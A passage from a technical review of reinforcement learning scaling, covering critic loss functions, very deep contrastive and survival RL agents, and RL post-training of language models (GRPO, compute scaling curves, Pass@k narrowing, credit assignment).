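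A test on stored Atari data kept the policy fixed by replacing Q-learning with SARSA, a related method that bootstraps from the next action in the data instead of the best-rated one. With SARSA, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. Bootstrapping alone can't account for the advantage, because SARSA also bootstraps. But SARSA avoids Q-learning's overestimation as well as its changing policy, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

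These tests on noise and changing targets explain why cross-entropy gives better agents at a given network size. They also make it plausible that squared error harms large networks more, but none of them tested this directly by varying network size.

### An easier loss to minimise

A later explanation concerns the shape of the loss. *XQC* (Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues, 2025) measured how sharply the critic's loss curves in different directions. The condition number is the ratio of the sharpest curvature to the flattest. If it is 100, a learning rate that removes all the error in the steepest direction in one step removes only 1% of the error in the flattest. Adam reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

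Palenicek and colleagues compared 12 critics on a simulated dog, covering every combination of two losses, three choices of normalisation, and weights with or without a fixed length. Cross-entropy gave much lower condition numbers than squared error. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, the condition number has an upper limit with cross-entropy and none with squared error. Critics with lower condition numbers tended to earn higher returns, although this correlation comes from only one task.

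The XQC agent combines cross-entropy with fixed-length weights and batch normalisation, which rescales signals using averages over a training batch. It performed about as well as SimbaV2 across 55 control tasks with roughly 4.5 times fewer parameters. Some of the gain from enlarging critics may therefore have come from making them easier to train, which better conditioning can achieve in a smaller critic.

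Cross-entropy can help even without a deep network. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) proved that a critic's average absolute error is a better guide to the quality of the resulting policy than its average squared error. Cross-entropy is more closely aligned with absolute error than squared error is, and algorithms that used cross-entropy could outperform those that used squared error in linear RL. This is another reason to separate the question of whether cross-entropy helps from the question of whether it improves scaling.

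Cross-entropy also doesn't always help. *Is Value Functions Estimation with Classification Plug-and-play for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) replaced the regression loss with cross-entropy in several offline algorithms. On a simulated cheetah with data from random actions, the change lowered the score of one algorithm, ReBRAC, from 29.5 to 13.4. With a mixture of mediocre and expert data, it raised the score slightly, from 101.1 to 103.5.

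The choice of label also matters in language models. *Start Classifying* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with PPO and changed only the critic's objective. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems was 15.9% with squared error, 14.9% with one-hot labels, 17.6% with two-hot labels and 18.7% with HL-Gauss. The critic was trained to predict the final pass-or-fail rewards, without bootstrapping. Cross-entropy can therefore help when the labels are observed outcomes, although the policy that produces them still changes.

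### A billion parameters with bootstrapping

*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) combined cross-entropy with the residual, normalised critic from BRO. Its agent, BRC, learns many tasks at once, with a learned vector for each task that the network uses to identify it. BRC gathers its own data and trains on bootstrapped targets.

Squared error is especially troublesome when many tasks are learned at once, because the tasks with the largest rewards dominate the updates. Rescaling the rewards only partly fixed this. Combining rescaling with cross-entropy kept the updates similar in size across tasks.

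On nine humanoid tasks, a plain SAC critic got worse as it grew, even when trained on the varied data from all nine. A critic with BRO's design improved with size under squared error, and did better still with cross-entropy. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of BRC's three main components and calculated the average contribution of each. The scaled-up critic accounted for about 60% of the improvement, so the network mattered more than the loss in this setting. Cross-entropy and the task lists accounted for the rest.

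The supply of data also mattered. BRC stopped improving at around 64 million parameters when it learned one task at a time, but was still improving beyond 250 million when it learned many tasks together. Both versions used the same loss and network design, so training on a single task can itself limit how large a network is useful. On a benchmark of 80 tasks, increasing the critic's size kept reducing the data needed, up to a billion parameters.

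An offline version of BRC was trained on expert data, with an added term for imitating that data. The online agent still outperformed it by nearly 20% on the 80 tasks.

### Learning which goals follow which actions

Classification losses leave the bootstrapped target in place, but contrastive RL removes it. The method suits tasks in which the agent has to reach a given goal, such as a position in a maze. Two networks form the critic. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a goal into a list $\psi(g)$. The score is higher when the two lists are closer together:

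$$f(s,a,g) = -\lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(g) \rVert$$

Each training batch contains pairs from recorded episodes. A pair consists of a state and action $(s_i, a_i)$ and a goal $g_i$ that the agent reached later in the same episode. The goals from the other pairs serve as wrong answers, and the critic has to pick out the right one. Its loss, InfoNCE, is the cross-entropy for this choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\log \frac{e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_i)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s_i,a_i,g_j)}}$$

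Suppose there are four goals, and the scores are −1 for the right one and −3, −3 and −4 for the others. The critic then gives the right goal a probability of 0.76, and the loss is 0.28. If all four scores were equal, the probability would be 0.25 and the loss 1.39. After training, a high score means the agent is likely to reach the goal if it takes that action in that state, and the actor learns to choose actions with high scores.

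The label in this loss comes from recorded experience, in which the agent reached $g_i$ after taking $a_i$. It doesn't depend on the network's own estimates, so a wrong estimate can't spread to other labels. The training data is still non-stationary, because old recordings go out of date as the policy improves.

### From four layers to a thousand

Wang and colleagues, who had pointed out how shallow most RL networks are, used contrastive RL to test much deeper ones. They trained agents on ten simulated tasks, enlarging the actor and both parts of the critic together. An agent's score was the number of steps it spent near the goal in a 1,000-step episode. The networks had residual blocks and layer normalisation, and removing the normalisation made the results much worse.

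| Task | Score with 4 layers | Score with 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm pushes a block (easy) | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 0.06 | 59 |

The paper describes these gains as 2- to 50-fold. The largest ratios come from tasks where the small network almost completely failed. In the humanoid's large maze, the ratio is about 1,000, but the deep agent still spent only 6% of the episode near the goal.

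Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. The jump came at 8 layers in the four-legged robot's large maze and at 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped maze. Behaviour changed too: on open ground, a humanoid with 4 layers fell or threw itself towards the goal, and one with 16 layers walked. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. The way performance is scored may explain part of the abruptness of these jumps, as with the block-stacking robot.

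In that maze, performance kept improving up to 1,024 layers. The actor's training became unstable at this depth, so only the critic had 1,024 layers and the actor had 512. The run took 134 hours, compared with about 3 hours for a 4-layer network.

Increasing depth also added fewer parameters than increasing width. A stack of $D$ layers with $W$ units each has roughly $D W^2$ parameters, so doubling the depth doubles the parameters and doubling the width quadruples them. The paper states this relationship the wrong way round, but its example fits the correct version, since 4 layers of 2,048 units have about 35 million parameters and 32 layers of 256 units have about 2 million. In three tasks, going from 4 to 8 layers at a width of 256 improved performance more than widening a 4-layer network to 2,048 units.

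The number of layers may not matter most, though. *ANCRe* (2026) learned where to place the shortcuts in a 16-layer network for contrastive RL, which then matched or beat a standard residual network four times deeper. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) gave the critic sequences of three actions instead of single actions. In the four-legged robot's hardest maze, a 2-layer network then performed about as well as a 16-layer network given single actions. Ordinary deep networks evidently use many of their layers inefficiently.

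### The shared-buffer experiment

A deeper network could do better because it learns more from the same experience or because it collects better experience. Wang and colleagues separated these effects by training three networks in parallel. One, the collector, acted in the environment and filled a replay buffer. The other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that buffer.

When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments. Both learners had the same data, so the difference came from what each network could learn from it. When the collector had only 4 layers, both learners did about equally badly.

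A larger network therefore helps little until the buffer covers enough of the environment, and a small network may never collect data with that coverage. This could explain why enlarging only the network, or only the dataset, can look useless in RL. This experiment doesn't show that passive learning works as well as acting, because it compares two passive learners. Ostrovski and colleagues compared a passive learner with the agent that collected its data.

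### Where extra depth did not help

On the same goal-reaching tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the networks deeper in three versions of SAC and the related algorithm TD3, all of which learn by TD. None of them benefited from more than 4 layers, and some got worse. But in the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agent did not beat standard SAC with a small network.

Methods that imitate the agent's own successful episodes also avoid bootstrapping, but the two that the team tested gained little from depth. One improved on the easy arm task, and neither performed meaningfully well on the humanoid or in the large maze. So removing bootstrapped targets isn't enough to restore scaling.

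Contrastive RL lost its advantage when it had to learn from a fixed dataset. In two of three offline environments, performance dropped sharply as the networks grew from 4 layers to 64, and in the third it rose slightly. Keeping the actor small and deepening only the critic didn't help. The deep learner in the shared-buffer experiment had also learned from another network's data, but that data kept changing as the collector improved. A fixed dataset provides no new experience, which may be why depth failed there.

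### Predicting the time to reach a goal

Survival RL offers a check on whether the gains from depth depend on InfoNCE in particular. It borrows from medical statistics, where survival analysis estimates how long it takes until an event occurs. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, train a critic to predict the hazard $h(t)$, the probability that the agent reaches the goal at step $t$ if it hasn't done so already. The probability $S(t)$ that it is still on its way after step $t$, and the value of the action, follow from the hazards:

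$$S(t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr), \qquad Q = -\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t S(t)$$

With a hazard of 0.2 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the value is about −3.8, which is the expected discounted cost if every step before arrival costs 1. The critic learns the hazards by classification from recorded arrival times. If a recording ends after 50 steps without an arrival, the loss lowers the predicted chance of arriving within those steps and doesn't depend on what happens later. The labels again don't include the network's own estimates.

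Survival RL with 32 layers clearly outperformed contrastive RL with up to 64 layers in 7 of 12 environments. Its advantage was largest in mazes for the four-legged robot, where it spent about 800 of the 1,000 steps at the goal. In a maze four times the usual size, with a billion transitions, survival RL succeeded more than 80% of the time, while contrastive RL succeeded less than 30% of the time. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues suggest that InfoNCE pushes the representations of similar states apart, which damages planning over long distances, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

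The benefit of depth appeared to depend on what the objective rewarded. The original survival objective counts only the time until first arrival at the goal. As the humanoid's network grew from 4 layers to 32, its success rate rose from below 40% to 100%, but the time it spent at the goal stayed close to zero because the humanoid had learned to lunge at the goal and fall over. When the team redefined arrival as staying at the goal for 32 steps in a row, both measures improved with depth.

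Survival RL still struggled with one task, the harder version of block pushing, because the arm rarely touched the block during exploration. This left the critic with few useful examples, and changing the training objective can't supply the missing experience.

### Which change made the difference?

The comparison between squared error and HL-Gauss best isolates the effect of the loss, especially in the 40-game test, where both versions learned from the same stored data. It is strong evidence that squared error limits the useful size of a network in some multi-game settings. Contrastive RL and SAC differ both in the loss and in whether they bootstrap, so comparing them can't show which difference allows deep networks to help.

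Other results show that larger networks can help without removing bootstrapping. BRC scaled to a billion parameters with bootstrapped targets. *TQL* (2026) also used them, and scaled transformer critics by preventing a collapse in attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to weigh different parts of its input. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (2025) found that larger critics made agents better at combining parts of separate paths into a new one, both in methods that bootstrap and in methods that learn from observed outcomes.

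Researchers can also change how the critic computes its value estimate. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) studies critics that compute the estimate over several steps and receive a training signal throughout. These critics kept more of their plasticity than standard critics as the TD targets changed. This supports the view that moving targets do less harm when the network and the loss are suited to them.

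The evidence from contrastive RL in particular comes from a setting where fresh data was plentiful. Its agents ran in 512 parallel simulators for 100 to 400 million steps and made only one update for every 40 steps, so there was little chance of the damage that comes from training repeatedly on a little early data. The thousand-layer results therefore show what depth can add in that setting, but not whether it would help a physical robot with a few hours of data.

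## How far do these problems affect reinforcement learning on language models?

RL now improves language models that have many billions of parameters and are hundreds of times larger than the critics that caused problems in simulated robotics. It also uses a lot of compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1.

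Reinforcement learning on language models is the best counterexample to the idea that RL can't make use of large networks. But the usual setup for language models differs from those for robotics and Atari in several ways, most of which remove or weaken a cause of poor scaling.

### A group of answers instead of a critic

A typical training run repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with known solutions.
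2. Have the model write several answers to each problem. Khatri and colleagues usually used 48 problems and 16 answers to each.
3. Check every final answer, and give it a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Update the model so that the tokens in the better answers become more probable and those in the worse answers less probable.

The best-known update rule is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each answer with the others in its group. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the advantage of that answer is

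$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87. Rare successes therefore have a stronger effect than common ones.

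Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. For each token, the program also calculates $\rho$, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

$$\min\bigl(\rho \hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\bigr)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. PPO limits its updates in the same way. The main difference is that PPO subtracts a critic's prediction from the reward, while GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

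### Which causes disappear or get weaker

GRPO has no critic, so it has no bootstrapped targets. The reward for a finished answer stays the same as the model changes, so errors can't pass from one target to the next, and the deadly triad can't arise. GRPO uses observed returns instead, which are noisy, and reduces the noise by averaging over many answers.

The model also doesn't start from random weights. A model that picked tokens at random would almost never solve a maths problem, so it would have almost no successes to reinforce. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the starting point matters. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied RL to chess puzzles. The reward was 1 only if every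 move in the solution was right.

The loss at the end of pretraining predicted how well a model would play chess after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. When the total compute budget was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A similar pattern held for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. Bansal and colleagues had found that RL can work very early in pretraining, but the chess results suggest that starting early is rarely the best use of compute.

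Pretraining also solves much of the architecture problem. Language models are transformers, which have residual connections and normalisation, and they have already trained successfully at full size before RL begins.

Fresh data is easy to get because the model writes it. In most of Khatri and colleagues' runs, 64 of 80 GPUs generated answers and the other 16 trained the model. The trainers could get up to eight updates ahead of the generators, so the data was slightly off-policy, but far less so than data from a replay buffer with a million old steps.

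Teams do reuse problems. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, kept the total amount of training fixed while shrinking the set of problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each 100 times led to overfitting. This reuse is milder than a high replay ratio because the model generates new answers each time a problem is repeated.

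Developers can also choose problems that the model already solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem once the model's success rate on it reached 90%, which raised the final score. Developers can't select problems this way when a robot has to learn a single hard task from scratch.

Rewards are still sparse when reinforcement learning is applied to language models. In Khatri and colleagues' standard setup, an answer could run to about 14,000 tokens and earned a single pass-or-fail reward, which carries at most one bit of information. The training data also keeps shifting, because every update changes the answers the model will write next.

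### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how the results of RL depend on compute. They measured the pass rate, the share of answers that were right, on 1,000 maths problems held out from training. For a given model and set of training problems, this curve fitted the pass rate $R_C$ after compute $C$:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

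$R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute increases. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute that gives half of the possible gain, and $B$ determines how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoidal, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Suppose the pass rate starts at 0.35 and has a ceiling of 0.65, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is 5,000 GPU-hours, and $B$ is 2. The pass rate is then 0.50 after 5,000 GPU-hours, 0.59 after 10,000, 0.63 after 20,000 and 0.645 after 40,000, so each doubling of compute adds much less than the one before.

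In the largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the second half. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also closely matched the results up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

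These forecasts are accurate, but they extend a run by a factor of only two or three. Zheng and colleagues forecast performance on StarPilot and Craftax over a hundredfold increase in compute. They also predicted the results of new runs with larger networks, which is harder than predicting the second half of a run already under way.

More importantly for scaling, the larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting models write longer answers also raised the ceiling, though it slowed early progress.

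Some versions of the algorithm did worse. The team's starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were running over the length limit. In another test, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The generating and training GPUs run different software, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, and this distorts the ratio $\rho$, which supervised training doesn't use. In the final recipe, the higher precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped the larger one.

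So the smooth curves come from recipes that researchers chose partly for their stability. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes large-scale RL as "notoriously prone to instability" and reports smooth gains from a new training system.

### Sigmoids and power laws

Forecasts of pretraining usually rely on a power law. For a pass rate, that would be

$$R_C = A - \frac{D}{C^B}$$

where $D$ is a constant. At high compute, the sigmoid turns into this formula with $D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^B$. In the example above, the sigmoid and the power law agree to within about 0.001 at 20,000 GPU-hours. At 2,500, the sigmoid gives 0.41 and the power law gives −0.55, which is impossible for a pass rate.

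The choice of formula matters when the forecast relies on early data. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their largest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 0.74. The sigmoid predicted 0.645 from either starting point, and the actual curve levelled off near 0.65.

The ceiling doesn't by itself show that RL scales worse than pretraining. A pass rate can't exceed 1, and fits of pretraining loss often include a floor. Pretraining teams also usually add new text as they add compute, while these RL runs repeatedly trained a model of fixed size on the same problems. The fair comparison would be with a language model trained for more and more passes over one dataset.

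Tan and colleagues did find a power law. They trained models from the Qwen2.5 family with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on maths problems and measured the failure rate $L$, which is 1 minus the pass rate:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $E(N)$ sets the starting level, and $k(N)$ is how efficiently the model uses compute to reduce failures. Larger models were more efficient, but with diminishing returns: $k$ reaches half its maximum at $N = N_0$ and three-quarters at $N = 3N_0$. Most of the efficiency gain came below 32 billion parameters. When compute was scarce, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could make more updates with the same amount of compute.

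When fitted to models of up to 32 billion parameters, the formula accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. It also fitted the Llama 3 family. But the gains didn't carry over well to other subjects. Training on maths barely improved programming or science, and larger models got worse at a logic puzzle.

A power law and a sigmoid can both fit because most runs cover only part of the curve. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) compared the sigmoid with a simpler rule in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 training steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable. When training continued to step 350, using nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler rule, while one trained on maths and programming levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts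 were reliable for maths but less so for programming and planning. A team therefore can't locate the ceiling from a short run, and forecasts that work in one subject may not work in another.

### More answers or more updates?

In language-model RL, a team can spend extra compute on more answers per problem, more problems per batch or more updates. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied this choice in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with three models. They measured compute by the number of answers the model writes:

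$$C = B_p \cdot n \cdot M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems per batch, $n$ the number of answers per problem and $M$ the number of updates.

The best number of answers per problem, $n$, rose with the budget and then levelled off. On problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time, it levelled off at 512, and 2,048 did no better. On harder problems it levelled off sooner. The number of problems per batch mattered less, within a moderate range. Khatri and colleagues found that $n$ hardly mattered for a fixed batch size, but they tested only 8 to 32 answers per problem.

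On easier problems, sampling more answers mainly made the model more consistent, while on harder ones it helped the model find rare successes. If the success rate is 1%, every attempt in a group of eight fails 92% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a group of 512. But very large groups use a lot of compute on problems the model still can't solve, which is probably why smaller groups gave a better average score on the hard set.

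Cheng, Xie and colleagues found that writing more answers per update was a better use of compute than making more updates. The reverse would be true if each problem had its own parameters, and they attribute the result to interference between problems. Even among problems that the model could initially solve 30% to 60% of the time, some ended training with a success rate near zero. Larger groups of answers spread the improvement more evenly across problems. Schaul and colleagues found similar interference in much smaller agents, so pretraining hasn't removed it.

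### Does RL narrow what a model can solve?

Interference could make a model better on average while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Researchers measure that range with Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 1% of the time, and after RL it solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 25.5% to 45%, but its Pass@256 falls from about 96% to 50%.

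In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported this pattern in real models. Models trained with RL solved more problems than the original models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) tracked the change during training on about 40,000 maths problems. Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256) fell below the original model's after about 300 steps and continued to decline.

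Their explanation starts from how an update on one answer affects another. Let $y$ be an answer to problem $x$, and $y'$ an answer to a different problem $x'$. For a small learning rate $\eta$,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, \hat{A}(x,y)\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x')$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, reinforcing the first answer makes the second less likely. As in Schaul and colleagues' small example, the model can then recover only by producing the second answer again, so it can permanently stop solving problems that it rarely solves. Larger falls in the probability of correct answers to other problems accompanied larger falls in Pass@128, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

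As a remedy, Nguyen, La and colleagues trained only on problems with a low initial success rate and added a term that preserves earlier behaviour. With these changes, Pass@k rose throughout training in a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

Other researchers have disputed how general the narrowing is. Liu and colleagues' ProRL study reported in 2025 that longer RL training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wen and colleagues pointed out that judging the reasoning as well as the final answer can change the comparison, because a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

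Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both effects in models of 12 billion and 14 billion parameters. RL most often raised accuracy on one attempt (Pass@1) and lowered Pass@1024, especially in maths. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL on maths problems raised the 14-billion-parameter model's Pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

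They also compared how the model solved 240 problems before and after RL. With equal numbers of usable answers, the average number of different strategies per problem fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same problem. Sixteen answers are too few to show that the strategy was new, since the original model may have used it rarely.

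Chess makes it easier to see what RL changes, because researchers can calculate the probability that a model assigns to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it often promoted correct moves that started with a probability below 5%, but it also often strengthened wrong moves. Pass@16, the share of puzzles solved at least once in 16 attempts, hardly changed in the larger models.

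So the narrowing is real but not inevitable. It matters less to someone who wants one reliable answer than to a team planning more RL, because the next round can only reinforce successes the model still produces.

### When supervised training goes on too long

Before RL, developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples so that it learns the right format and some useful methods. *When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that too much of this supervised fine-tuning can make a model hard to improve with RL. The paper compared a 4-billion-parameter model after 2 and 32 passes of fine-tuning on the same maths examples.

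| | 2 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Score on a maths benchmark, one attempt | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| Extra points from several attempts | 15.3 | 11.2 |
| Entropy per token | 0.184 | 0.024 |

Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over several possible next tokens and near zero when it is almost certain of one. The heavily trained model scored slightly higher on a single attempt, but it had become much more certain and its answers varied less. It then gained much less from RL on both maths and other tasks.

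Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity. Part of it may be a loss of exploration, since GRPO has little to compare when a model keeps writing nearly the same answer. Grieco and colleagues found something similar in PPO, where a robot's policy looked unable to learn because the spread of its actions was shrinking.

Low variety can't be the whole explanation, though. The heavily trained model had much larger gradients during RL than the other one, yet its weights moved less. One possible reason is that gradients from successive batches pointed in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out. Fine-tuning had also moved a small number of weights very far from their original values, and RL didn't undo these changes.

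The remedy averages the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original, then restores the neurons most responsible for the excessive certainty to their original values. This consistently improved RL results. It resembles the resets in earlier deep RL, except that the neurons return to pretrained values instead of random ones. Thirty-two passes is an extreme case, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

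### Rewards that ignore the answer

RL can also expose a model to unreliable rewards, for example from a grader that scores the same answer differently each time. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, November 2026) tested whether such rewards damage later learning, using a design from experiments on learned helplessness in dogs. Two identical copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters played a simple game in which they chose twice between two buttons. One copy's rewards depended on its choices. The other, "yoked" copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it chose.

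Both copies then learned a new task. The copy whose rewards had depended on its choices learned faster in all eight pairs, and its reward over the test was 4.0 percentage points higher on average. But the yoked copies learned about as fast as copies that had done no reward learning, so the uninformative rewards had done little or no harm. The difference arose mostly because informative rewards had helped.

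The two copies had also practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both trained on the same fixed answers and received the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on its answers again learned a new task faster, in all 16 pairs.

In this experiment, RL with informative rewards made later learning faster, which is the opposite of plasticity loss. The experiment used small models, simple games and only 64 updates of reward training, so it doesn't rule out damage from much longer training. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found plasticity loss in pretraining only after billions of tokens.

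### Which turn deserved the credit?

Language models increasingly work as agents that take dozens of actions, such as searching files, running code and calling other programs, before anyone knows whether they have succeeded. GRPO gives every step in an episode the same credit, so it makes harmful steps in successful episodes more likely and useful steps in failed ones less likely. Averaging over many episodes removes these errors, as in the earlier example with 100 choices, but longer tasks need more episodes. Groups in which every episode has the same result still provide no training signal.

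Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, address this with process rewards, which score individual steps as well as the final result. A separate language model judges each turn on three questions: whether it obeyed the task's requirements, whether it used the information already available, and whether it made progress. Fixed rules turn these judgements into a score. Progress is worth $p = 0.5$ and good use of information $a = 0.3$, while a serious error in either counts as −0.6. The two combine as

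$$u = \max(p, a, 0) + \min(p, a, 0)$$

Suppose an agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but overlooks another that it has already seen. It made progress (+0.5) but misused information (−0.6), so the turn scores −0.1. A turn that breaks a core requirement of the task can score at most −0.9. A program also limits the score when an action fails to run. ProCAP then adds the scores, measured relative to the group's average, to GRPO's usual advantage.

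Across three sets of agent tasks, ProCAP averaged 50.4 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 65.1 with a 9-billion-parameter one. It beat GRPO by 4.1 and 9.9 points, and the best competing process-reward method by 5.9 and 5.4. So the best competitor did worse than plain GRPO with the smaller model, which means process rewards don't always help. ProCAP also receives information that GRPO doesn't, because the judge adds its own knowledge of what a sensible step looks like. The gain therefore comes from better feedback as well as from a better division of the same reward.

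Other methods are designed to extract more information from the final outcomes. GiGPO, from 2025, finds states that several episodes pass through and compares what happened after each action taken there. This works only when states recur, which is less common in open-ended tasks.

PROVER, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), picks out a stretch of an episode that may have been decisive and runs new continuations from just before and just after it. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed from before the stretch and 6 of 8 from after it, the stretch raised the estimated chance of success by 0.375, and PROVER gives its tokens extra credit. The estimate doesn't depend on a critic, but the continuations require extra compute, and eight on each side give only a rough estimate.

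*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It combines credit for the whole episode with credit for each step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the agent's response was, which the program has already calculated. With models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, it had the highest average success rate of the methods compared on a text-based household task and a simulated online shop. *AgentOPSD* (2026) instead compares the probability of the agent's actions with their probability under a teacher that has extra information.

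The remaining option is to bring back a learned critic. PPO had one, but it performed badly on long chains of reasoning, and GRPO dropped it partly to save the computation that another large network requires. VAPO, a 2025 method that Khatri and colleagues describe, trains the critic before RL begins and adjusts how much it relies on the critic's estimates according to the answer's length. VAPO outperformed GRPO and a popular variant of it, and ByteDance has used it to train large mixture-of-experts models.

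A learned critic needs no extra continuations, so it becomes more attractive as episodes get longer. But if the critic bootstraps, the risk of compounding errors returns. VAPO shows that a critic can work at this scale on long answers. Evidence from offline RL suggests that making one work for agents that act over hundreds of turns would take more than a larger network.
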